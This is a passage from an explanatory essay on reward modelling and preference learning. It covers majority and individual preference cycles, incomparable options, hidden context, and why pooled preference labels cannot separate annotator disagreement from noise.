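Liu and colleagues treat the answers as a fixed list of distinct options, but a reward model cannot tell apart answers with the same features. As the previous section explained, Dong and colleagues therefore divide the excess loss, the part above the unavoidable minimum, into the loss from merging distinct answers and the loss from preferences that scores cannot reconcile. Each annotator in their model has a private score for every answer and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the pooled preference p is the average of those choice probabilities. For each pair of answers, let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart from it. The excess loss is then exactly

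average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, predicted probability)

where KL is the extra loss from predicting with the second probability when the first is correct. The split has no remainder because the reward model must make the same prediction for all pairs with the same features, and p̃ is their average. Statisticians split variance into a part within groups and a part between groups for the same reason.

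Dong and colleagues call the first term the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost. If the features are the same for every answer, p̃ is 1/2 everywhere and equal scores fit it perfectly, so all the loss is embedding loss. If every answer has its own features, p̃ equals p and all the loss is agreement cost.

Between these extremes, the proofs establish only part of a simple trade-off. When new features are added and the old ones are kept, the average squared gap between p and p̃ cannot grow, but the proofs show only that a lower bound on the agreement cost does not fall. The agreement cost itself could rise or fall with any particular feature. The bound counts cycles in which each answer beats the next by at least a chosen margin, so cycles with very small margins contribute little. Agreement cost can also arise without cycles, as in the mixture of decided and indifferent annotators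 described earlier, whose majority preferences form a consistent ranking.

Training the features and the scores together may not find the best balance. Dong and colleagues study repeated rounds in which the policy shifts towards high-scoring answers and the developer refits the reward model on the new answers. They find no guarantee that this procedure reduces either the squared gap or the frequency of cycles. Cycles become more frequent when the answers that form them also tend to score well.

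For example, suppose A, B and C form Condorcet's cycle and all three beat a poor answer, D. If the policy writes the four answers equally often, three independent samples form a cycle about 9% of the time. The reward model correctly scores D below the others but gives A, B and C equal scores, which cannot represent the cycle. Training on these scores pushes D out, and three samples then form a cycle about 22% of the time.

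In Dong and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the features became more detailed. The researchers used a synthetic dataset, joke ratings from Jester, sushi rankings from Sushi and judgments of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. They converted the Jester ratings into comparisons by checking which joke each person rated higher, and the Sushi rankings into win rates. They represented each joke, sushi type or reply with features from a general-purpose language encoder, varied the number of dimensions, and fitted one score to each group of items that the features could not distinguish.

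The Jester and Sushi results are particularly relevant to Condorcet's problem because each person's ratings or rankings put the items in order, so no individual could have expressed a cycle. Any inconsistency that affected the scores must therefore have arisen when the researchers combined people's preferences. It may not have been a majority cycle, and some of it may have been sampling noise.

The rise in agreement cost is less surprising than it first appears, because the cost is zero when all items share the same features and equals the entire misfit once every item has its own. The size of that final misfit is more informative than the upward slope. The experiments with direct preference optimisation are also weaker evidence about training, because the researchers scored the items with a fixed policy rather than training one on these preferences.

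### Cycles in recorded votes

In the Chatbot Arena test described in the previous section, Xing found a slightly larger cyclic part than chance would usually produce (p = 0.008). The result depends somewhat on how Xing prepared the data. The original dataset had 57,477 votes on 64 models, and the main test excludes the 31% of votes that were ties. Raising the minimum number of decisive votes per pair from 100 to 200 gave the same p-value, and lowering it to 50 gave 0.046. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides raised the p-value to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess was not significant at all when sparsely compared pairs were also included. Xing suggests that the many uninformative votes diluted the signal. No particular cycle stood out. The most extreme set of three models was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given the number of sets checked.

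Because this test compares whole models, differences between prompts can produce a cycle just as differences between Condorcet's annotators do. Suppose everyone agrees that the models rank A, B, C on coding prompts, B, C, A on factual questions, and C, A, B on requests for stories. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, even though no two voters disagree about any answer. A reward model could represent all of those preferences, because it scores answers to each prompt separately. Adding up the votes by model can also hide cycles among answers, because cycles that run in different directions on different prompts may cancel out.

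Majority cycles are uncommon in elections. In a 2014 review of published studies, the political scientist Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 cases of Condorcet's paradox in 265 elections, about 9%. That is probably an overestimate, since researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without. The economists Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann extracted 883 three-candidate contests from real ranked ballots and found cycles in fewer than 1%, whereas random rankings would produce them in nearly 9% of contests that large. Cycles do occur in large electorates, and Liu and colleagues cite a documented case, but voters' rankings are much more orderly than random ones.

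In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority cycles cannot arise if the options lie along a line and each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal point. Political candidates often line up roughly this way, from left to right. Under Black's conditions, nobody choosing between left, centre and right ranks the centre last. Condorcet's example breaks this pattern because each of the three options is somebody's last choice, so none can be in the middle.

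Some disagreements about chatbot answers may have the same structure, such as when the answers differ only in length. But answers can differ in length, accuracy, tone and willingness to help at once, and Black's guarantee does not extend to preferences over several dimensions. The low rate of cycles in elections is therefore a reason to doubt predictions based on random rankings, but only weak evidence of how often group preferences over answers form cycles.

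Measuring that rate directly would take many more labels per pair than developers usually collect. If 60% of people prefer each answer in a cycle to the next, the cycle sum is 1.22. With four independent labels per pair, as in MultiPref, the standard error of the estimated sum is roughly 1.8, so the cycle would be indistinguishable from noise. With 100 labels per pair, the standard error falls to about 0.35 and the cycle would be clearly visible.

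## Conflicting values within one person

One person who judges answers on several criteria can produce a cycle of preferences, as Condorcet's three annotators did. Suppose she rates three answers from 1 to 3 on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and prefers whichever of two answers scores higher on more criteria.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
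| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on brevity and warmth, C beats B on accuracy and warmth, and A beats C on accuracy and brevity. She therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Each criterion alone ranks the answers consistently, but preferring whichever answer wins on a majority of criteria produces a cycle.

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between each pair of three imaginary marriage partners, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen chose in a cycle, preferring the first partner to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each student judged each pair only once, so a slip or a change of mind could account for some of the cycles.

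### Tversky's experiments

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether people would repeat their cyclic preferences when they faced the same choices many times. He used five gambles, each paying a stated sum with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
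| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and take the higher payoff, choosing a over b, b over c, and so on. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because e's chance of winning was obviously higher.

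Tversky tested eighteen Harvard undergraduates in a first session and kept the eight who preferred the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also preferred gamble e to gamble a. These eight then judged every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with unrelated gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering earlier choices.

Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, and five of the six were statistically significant by Tversky's test. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. The log-odds around this loop add up to about 7.7, but under any set of Bradley-Terry scores they would add up to zero.

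Tversky selected the participants for their tendency to form cycles, so six out of eight isn't an estimate of how common cycles are. He said he wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced, not whether preferences in general are transitive. Small changes to the gambles also affected how many people met the selection criterion. When 36 other students tried three versions of the set, 13 met it with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were further apart.

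A second experiment more closely resembles how people judge chatbot answers. Students chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again used a first session to select participants, this time 15 out of 36, and tailored the profiles to each person's choices in that session. Their later choices formed cycles in about 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with about 20% expected if their underlying majority preferences had been transitive.

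Tversky's first explanation is a threshold rule called a lexicographic semiorder. A person compares the options on the most important criterion and decides by it if the difference is large enough. Otherwise she uses the next criterion. One participant described his choices between the gambles in almost exactly these terms, then said he didn't think his choices would lead to cycles.

Tversky also proposed a more general model in which the person ignores nothing. For each criterion she takes the gap between the two options and converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, then adds these up:

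strength of preference for A over B = φ₁(gap on criterion 1) + φ₂(gap on criterion 2) + …

Each function φ describes how much a gap of a given size counts on that criterion. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, these preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every φ is linear, so that a gap twice as large counts twice as much. In that case the sum equals a total for A minus a total for B, so each option has a single score.

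The three answers at the start of this section show what happens otherwise. A leads B by 2 on accuracy, B leads C by 2 on brevity, and C leads A by 2 on warmth. In each pair, the first answer trails by 1 on the other two criteria. If gaps count in proportion to their size, every comparison comes to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and all three answers tie. If a gap of 2 counts less than twice as much as a gap of 1, the person prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, just as she would by counting wins. If it counts more than twice as much, the cycle reverses.

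Tversky expected that showing options one at a time would encourage people to judge each as a whole, while laying them out criterion by criterion would encourage people to compare the differences on each criterion. If he is right, an annotator who sees two answers side by side may be more likely to express cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) than one who rates each answer separately.

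### Changing preferences or real cycles

One person's choices on different occasions can form a cycle for the same reason that a group's can. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic who meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings, and the three possible meeting places have a different order of distance from each one. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, but over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

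Changing preferences of this kind can explain only some patterns. The previous section showed that when every annotator ranks three answers consistently, the three probabilities around a cycle add up to at most 2. The same limit applies to one person whose ranking changes over time. For a cycle of five options, the limit is 4, because a ranking can agree with at most four of the five choices. The five probabilities for Tversky's first participant add up to 4.10, but Regenwetter and colleagues tested all such limits together and found that chance could easily explain this participant's excess (p = 0.34). The third participant's total is 4.25, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.01).

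Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded the limits, but only the third participant did so clearly, with another on the borderline at p = 0.05. An earlier reanalysis had found a statistical error in Tversky's own test. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, updating the payoffs for inflation and again asking for 20 judgments per pair. One student exceeded the limits significantly, and the same student did so with a second set of cash gambles. Nobody did so with gambles for prizes such as film rentals.

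These results show that changing transitive preferences could have produced nearly all the data, but they don't prove that this happened. Such preferences would also still be a problem for a scalar reward function. The academic's choices have the same probabilities as the two-to-one cycle, so a reward model fitted to them would give all three meeting places the same score. It could do better only if its input also included where she was teaching.

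Later studies differ on how often the cycles are real. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fitted any version of the threshold rule, and *Risky decision making* (2016) found very few participants, if any, with truly cyclic preferences. But Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications and found more such people. For 27 of the 90 people in their data, the best-supported model predicted choices outside the limits that changing transitive preferences allow. Including the people whom two of the studies had screened out as unlikely to form cycles lowers the share from 30% to 23%.

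A version of Tversky's more general model fitted most of the cycles that Ranyard and colleagues found better than the threshold rule did. This may explain part of the conflict with Birnbaum, since evidence against the threshold rule is not evidence against every way of forming cycles. Regenwetter's own replication remained an exception in the new analysis, with only one of its 18 participants showing such cycles.

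*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used response times to separate real preference cycles from noise. People choose more slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when random error is most likely to reverse a choice. If noise produced the cycles, most of them should include at least one slow choice. In one dataset, 54% of the apparent cycles consisted entirely of fast choices, and in another, 90% did.

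Their main test identifies pairs in which the person chose A within any given time limit at least as often as B, and more often for some limits. If she chooses faster when her preference is stronger, then she prefers A by any given amount or more at least as often as she prefers B by that much. Her average utility for A must therefore be higher, even if her utilities change from one occasion to the next. Average utilities give each option one number, so they can't form a cycle. A cycle made up of such pairs therefore can't be explained by random error or by changing transitive preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the cycles are real.

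The test assumes that speed reflects strength in the same way throughout an experiment. The two studies are also not independent, because one of the test's two datasets is among the five that Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed, and is the one where they found the most cycles. Overall, the evidence suggests that a minority of people form real cycles in experiments designed to produce them. All of these tests used gambles, so the rate for chatbot answers could be quite different.

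### When a small improvement settles nothing

Regenwetter and colleagues point out another weakness in most of these experiments. Participants had to choose one gamble from every pair, even if they had no preference. Some may have found the gambles incomparable.

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang distinguish incomparability from a tie by making a small improvement to one option, the test applied earlier to the two goldfish poems. Suppose answer A is more accurate, answer B is warmer, and a person prefers neither. Correcting one small error in A gives A+, which she prefers to A. But she may still have no preference between A+ and B, because the correction doesn't help her weigh accuracy against warmth.

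Suppose a person prefers neither A nor B to the other. She prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A itself, but she doesn't prefer A+ to B. No single score can represent these preferences. A and B must have equal scores because she prefers neither to the other. A+ must score higher than A, so it must also score higher than B, which would wrongly imply that she prefers A+ to B.

When a person is forced to choose between options she can't compare, her choices become inconsistent in a way that Bradley-Terry can't fit. Suppose she chooses A+ over A 90% of the time and picks at random whenever B is involved. The log-odds around the loop add up to about 2.2, but Bradley-Terry requires them to add up to zero. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best-fitting scores put B halfway between A and A+. They predict that she chooses A+ over B 64% of the time and B over A equally often, although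 she has no preference in either case.

### Several utility functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can represent incomparability if one option counts as better only when it is better on all of them. Suppose the answers have these ratings:

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| A+ | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Each column serves as a utility function. The person prefers A+ to A because it is better on both. She has no preference between A and B because A is better on accuracy but worse on warmth. She also has no preference between A+ and B, because A+ is higher on accuracy (2.1 against 1) but lower on warmth (1.1 against 2).

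The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under fairly mild conditions, a person with incomplete preferences still has a utility function that gives one option a higher number than another whenever she prefers it. But the function may also give one option a higher number when she has no preference between the two. Adding up the ratings in the table gives such a function, with 3 for A, 3 for B and 3.2 for A+. It correctly puts A+ above A, but it also puts A+ above B, even though she has no preference between them.

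Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can also capture which options a person leaves unranked. They kept von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences over lotteries, with a suitable form of continuity, but dropped completeness. Under these conditions, there is a set of utility functions such that the person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high on every function in the set. If the set can be reduced to one function, the preferences are complete and the result is the original theorem.

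A set can also represent different degrees of incomparability. Suppose the person thinks accuracy should have a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with warmth getting the rest. Each accuracy weight w gives a utility function that assigns 1 + w to A, 2 − w to B and 1.1 + w to A+. A+ beats B only when w is above 0.45, so the two are still incomparable. If A improved by 0.3 on both criteria instead of 0.1, it would beat B for every weight in the range. The narrower the range of weights she accepts, the smaller the improvement needed to settle the comparison.

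This approach cannot represent cycles. If A is better than B on every function and B is better than C on every function, then A is better than C on every function, so the preferences are always transitive. The rule gives no preferences among the three answers at the start of this section, because each answer beats each of the others on at least one criterion. The same nine ratings can therefore produce a cycle if the person counts wins, a tie if they add up the ratings, or incomparable answers if they require a win on every criterion.

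Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that reward functions are unsuitable for representing much of what people value because they assume complete preferences. In their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and the values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. They conclude that learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks and for situations where people are willing to put their values on one scale. They would align a general-purpose assistant with standards for what a good assistant does, rather than with the user's preferences, and the people affected would negotiate and agree on those standards.

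Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list vector utilities, like the pairs of ratings above, and interval utilities as technical alternatives for representing incomplete preferences. Vectors can represent some preferences that intervals can't. With intervals, each option has a range of values, and on the usual reading one option is better than another only if its whole range is higher. Suppose there is also an improved version of B, called B+, that the person prefers to B but can't compare with A. All of A+'s range must lie above A's, and all of B+'s above B's. A+ isn't better than B, so the bottom of A+'s range is no higher than the top of B's. All of B+'s range is therefore above A's, which would make B+ better than A, even though the person can't compare them. Vectors can represent these preferences by giving B+ ratings of 1.1 and 2.1.

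### Mistakes to correct or conflicts to keep

One could still argue that a reward model should give consistent scores. On this view, cyclic preferences are mistakes and being unable to compare two options is a sign that a person hasn't finished thinking, so a good model should work out what she would prefer on reflection instead of copying her confusion.

In interviews, the vast majority of Tversky's participants said that people's preferences are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own choices had not been. One of them, when he saw the record of his choices, said he must have made a mistake. Tversky also cites a 1965 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon as evidence that people who see cycles in their own choices tend to change those choices to remove them. A person who keeps her cyclic preferences may pay for a series of swaps and end up with what she started with.

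Tversky doubted that the cycles were necessarily irrational. Comparing options one criterion at a time saves effort and usually gives a good approximation to what he called a person's "true preference". The participant who admitted a mistake also thought the threshold rule was a reasonable way to choose. But if the rule only approximates the true preference, that supports correcting its errors, since the developer presumably wants the true preference.

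The harder problem is knowing which choice to correct. Tversky describes a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089. He adds power steering because the extra cost seems negligible, then a radio, then power brakes, and ends up with a car that costs $2,593. At that point he would rather have the basic model. Perhaps some of the accessories weren't worth their price, or perhaps he is wrong to balk at the total. He could work out which by thinking about it, but we can't tell from his choices alone.

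Fitting a reward model removes the cycle without answering that question. As the two-to-one cycle showed, which answer the model ranks first may depend only on which pair has the most labels. People who think cycles are mistakes have good reason to want them resolved, but not by label counts. Showing annotators their own cycles and asking them to reconsider would be closer to what these people want.

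The philosopher Donald Regan similarly argued that when we seem unable to compare two valuable things, we just don't know which is better. Chang replies with examples where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. A person who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to her, and making the tea slightly more fragrant may not change that. It is hard to see what she could still not know about her own taste. The philosopher John Broome suggests that "better" is vague in such cases. A set of utility functions also fits his view, with each function representing one acceptable way to make the word precise.

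More time to think would help distinguish these explanations. An annotator who hasn't finished deliberating should eventually settle on one answer and choose it again when asked later. But even a stable choice might not reveal a preference she had all along. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that people construct preferences from their values, she may have created it while deciding, and could have decided differently in another context. A reward model that ranks the answers before she has thought about them would then be making that decision for her.

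## Why preference labels do not separate disagreement from noise

Suppose the prompt is "How do I back up my laptop?" and 70% of choices go to answer A and 30% to answer B. A Bradley-Terry model fits this split by scoring A 0.85 above B, whatever the cause. At least four different situations could produce the same split.

The answers may be almost equally good, and each annotator would choose A about seven times out of ten if asked repeatedly. A reward gap of 0.85 describes these annotators well, and a chatbot that sometimes gives B does little harm.

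Alternatively, A may be a full explanation, which 70% of annotators always want, and B a three-line list, which the other 30% always want. The chatbot should find out which one the user wants. If it can give only one answer, the developer has to decide whose preference counts.

B may also contain a command that overwrites the user's files. Forty percent of annotators notice the command and choose A. The other 60% miss it and pick at random, which gives A another 30%. The developer should ask annotators to test the commands, after which B's score should fall far below A's.

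Annotators may also disagree because the prompt leaves out something important. If answer A gives instructions for Windows and answer B for a Mac, 70% of annotators might choose A because they pictured a Windows laptop. They all agree on which answer suits which machine, so the chatbot should ask which one the user has or cover both.

A reward model scores A higher by the same margin in all four cases, so training favours A equally strongly in each, which is right for the dangerous command but wrong for Mac users.

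As with the pet question, an even split between firm camps gives the two answers equal scores, just as indifference would.

### How much the labels leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what anonymous forced choices can reveal. They count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0, and assume that people with no preference choose at random. Three quantities then describe a pair of answers:

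- **μ** is the average judgment over the whole population. For a 70/30 split it is 0.4.
- **τ** is the variance between annotators' personal averages. It is zero if everyone wavers in the same way.
- **α** is the share of judgments in which the annotator has no preference.

The labels determine μ and nothing else. Any values of α and τ fit them as long as α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². All of these populations produce a 70/30 split:

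| Population | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

Up to 60% of the judgments behind a 70/30 split could therefore come from people with no preference. With an even split, all of them could. No statistical test on these labels can reliably tell such populations apart, even with unlimited data, because the labels have the same distribution in each case.

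### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024), use the term hidden context for anything that affects a preference but is not given to the reward model. The type of laptop is hidden context in the backup example, and so is an annotator's taste for long explanations. If z stands for the hidden context, the pooled preference is

P(A ≻ B) = average over z of σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

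The answer to a factual question can depend on unstated context too. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 for someone thinking of the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for someone thinking of the formation of Malaysia, which also took in Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

Pooling also hides how much each answer matters to people. Suppose the 70% with Windows laptops prefer A by 5 points and the 30% with Macs prefer B by 5. The average reward is 2 points higher for A than for B, and 69.7% of choices go to A. Now suppose the Mac users prefer B by 20 points, perhaps because the Windows instructions would waste their afternoon. The average reward is now 2.5 points higher for B, but 69.5% of choices still go to A. The Mac users already chose B almost every time, so a stronger preference hardly changes their choices.

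*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences, and notes that Siththaranjan and colleagues had observed this earlier. It also argues that the average reward is the best target for a developer who must serve everyone with a single policy. Standard training instead ranks answers by Borda count, which can order them differently.

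### Differences that annotators miss

Xing offers a model of what happens when annotators overlook something like the dangerous command. It assumes that each answer has a true value R, the value an annotator would give it after taking in everything relevant. The log-odds of her actual choice are

ℓ(A,B) = default + attention × (R(A) − R(B))

Attention is zero or more and can vary from pair to pair. The default includes anything that makes the annotator favor an answer regardless of the answer's value, such as its position on the screen or its formatting.

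The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people decide how much information to gather when gathering it takes effort. Under the best strategy, differences in value influence the choice less when they take more effort to detect. An annotator can see at a glance that an answer is incoherent, but she might have to run a command to find out that it deletes files. Xing derives the formula for a choice based on particular evidence, then uses it as a simplified model of overall choice rates.

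A 70/30 split means only that the right-hand side of the formula equals 0.85. Many combinations give that total:

| True advantage of A | Attention | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| 8.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.85 |

In the last row, B is the better answer, but the default is strong enough to make most people choose A. Xing proves that for any set of comparisons, any true values and any levels of attention, there are defaults that reproduce the observed probabilities exactly. More labels or a larger network would not help choose between these explanations, because they all fit the data equally well.

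If we assume that there are no defaults, the majority's choice must be the better answer, but we still can't tell from the labels how much better it is. An even split is consistent with a true difference of any size, because attention could be zero.

The proof lets the default take any value on every pair, but some real defaults follow a pattern that developers can use. If annotators tend to choose whichever answer is on the left, the developer can swap the positions for half of the annotators and average the two sets of log-odds, which cancels the effect. Swapping doesn't work if annotators favour a familiar format, because the format stays with the answer wherever it appears. Xing points out that such a default can act like a bonus added to each answer's score. If attention is also the same for every pair, the log-odds still add to zero around every loop, so the reward model fits them perfectly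 while rewarding the format.

Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose one answer is better by 2 points, attention is known and there are no defaults. By Xing's lower bound, finding the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 2 labels when attention is 1 and at least 82 when attention is 0.1. The bound grows with the inverse square of attention. If annotators are missing the difference, extra labels on an evenly split pair add almost nothing, even though it may look like the best place to collect them because the next label is hardest to predict there.

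### Choosing from two answers or three

Asking annotators to choose from more than two answers can reveal some of what pairwise comparisons hide. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, overstates a result from *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) when it states that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. The survey also credits the result to the wrong authors.

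In this model, each annotator scores an answer with a weighted sum of its features, such as length and formality, using her own weights. She then chooses between answers with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer wants to learn how the weights vary across the population, but each annotator makes only one choice.

Pairwise labels can't separate disagreement from noise because opposite preferences cancel. If half the annotators have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, they split evenly on every pair of answers, since σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. This is true for any weights, so the developer can't tell a population strongly divided over length from one divided over formality, or from one that doesn't care about either.

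The cancellation also affects uneven splits. The 30% who always want the list offset 30% of the people who always want the long backup explanation, which leaves 40% who want the explanation. If the two offsetting groups chose at random instead, the labels would still split 70/30 on average.

Asking annotators to choose from three answers can distinguish disagreement from noise when pairwise comparisons cannot. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have length scores of −1, 0 and 1, and half the annotators put a weight of 2 on length while the other half put a weight of −2. Every pair splits evenly. But when annotators pick their favourite of the three, about 44% choose the short answer, 44% the long one and 12% the medium one. If nobody cared about length, each answer would get a third of the choices.

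Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and coauthors, which shows that choices of this kind can determine the whole distribution of weights. One choice per annotator is enough, and she only has to name a favourite, but the number of annotators must grow without limit. The theorem also has these conditions:

- Annotators choose from at least three answers.
- The answers' features vary freely in every direction around zero.
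- An annotator's weights are unrelated to the answers she sees.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, average squares and higher powers to determine it.

Real answers may not meet the second condition, since features such as length and detail tend to vary together. The theorem also assumes that the random part of each person's choice follows a known formula. If someone cares a lot about accuracy but reads carelessly, her low attention shrinks all her weights, and she looks like someone who cares less. Three-way choices therefore help reveal opposing camps but don't solve Xing's problem.

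They are also not strictly necessary, although the survey claims they are. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that pairs can work if each annotator compares enough varied answers and the developer records who made each choice. Each annotator would have to judge at least as many pairs as there are features, which could mean thousands for a neural reward model.

An experiment tested the idea on simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice, and an algorithm tried to infer the groups and train a model for each. When annotators chose between two options, the best model for each of the two opposing groups predicted 52% and 55% of that group's preferences. When they chose among three, the figure was 58% for both groups. Models trained with known group membership reached 76% and 77%, so three-way choices closed only a small part of the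 gap.

Giving each answer a spread as well as an average score does not reliably separate contested answers from mediocre ones. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise comparisons don't determine the scale of either the spread or the average. Under their model, which uses the normal curve, a 70/30 split fits a gap of 0.74 between the average scores if both answers have a standard deviation of 1, and a gap of 7.4 if both have a standard deviation of 10.

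The proposed solution is to add two coarse labels for each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. Suppose the threshold for acceptable is 0 and the threshold for excellent is 2. If 84% of judgments call an answer acceptable and 16% call it excellent, its average score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. With 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

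In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the coarse labels from other reward models and from language-model judges, so the spread partly reflects those systems rather than the annotators. Even with human labels, a large spread could mean that people disagree or that individuals label inconsistently. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also fits a scale to preference data, but does not interpret that scale as annotation noise, because disagreement can reflect unclear tasks or legitimate differences in preference.

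### Evidence from annotators

Split votes are common in preference data, but annotators' wavering alone could produce many of them. If four annotators each independently choose A 90% of the time, they split on about 34% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues found conflicts in over 30% of examples, but that frequency alone doesn't establish disagreement. The sources of conflict they identified are stronger evidence. These include unclear prompts, differences in response style and refusals, though they call for different remedies. When a prompt is unclear, like the laptop question that doesn't mention the operating system, people who answer it differently may have no conflict of values.

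Chua and colleagues gave annotators more freedom to express their views. They recruited 20 Malaysians and wrote prompts based on Malaysian online discussions. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the participants. Keeping only the most accepted answer would have discarded the others.

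This shows that a single winner hides other acceptable answers, but not that participants disagreed systematically. They accepted 65% of the answers they judged. If each judgment had been random, with an independent 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The written explanations are better evidence of systematic disagreement, since some participants gave coherent local, practical or cultural reasons for accepting an answer that the single-winner rule would have discarded.

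Only repeated judgments from the same person can show directly whether she wavers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found some in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of language models' answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries. They compared ratings that one person had given to nearly identical exchanges and counted a difference of 15 points or more on the 100-point scale as inconsistent. Of 683 pairs of ratings, 136 (20%) were inconsistent, but the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of her own pairs. Both figures can be right only if the people with the most repeated ratings were much more consistent than the typical annotator.

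In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases (57%) as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers given by people who have no real opinion. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant at the time. In one of these, an annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model first at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

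The 57% covers only cases that Ghafouri and colleagues had already selected for being inconsistent, so it does not mean that most preference labels are empty. They also classified these cases partly by content, treating a greeting as something nobody could have a stable preference about. Hidden context could also explain some of the changes, because PRISM participants began by rating answers from several models side by side. The same greeting might have looked good next to one set of replies and dull next to another.

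In PluriHarms, the second dataset Ghafouri and colleagues studied, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers examined three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning but differently worded. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and by 15 points or less in 71%. Most people gave fairly stable ratings, but a substantial minority seemed to react to the wording.

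This inconsistency would not simply average out, because the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the difference in ratings may come from the scale, since anyone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also do not know whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model. If the inconsistent annotators were weighing real considerations on both sides, removing them would discard part of the population's views.

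### Data that would separate the cases

Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated judgments reveal lasting differences between people. The chance that two different annotators disagree, minus the chance that one annotator contradicts herself on a second try, equals τ/2. The backup example shows how this works:

| Cause of the 70/30 split | Two people disagree | One person contradicts herself |
|---|---|---|
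| Everyone wavers | 42% | 42% |
| Opposing camps | 42% | 0% |
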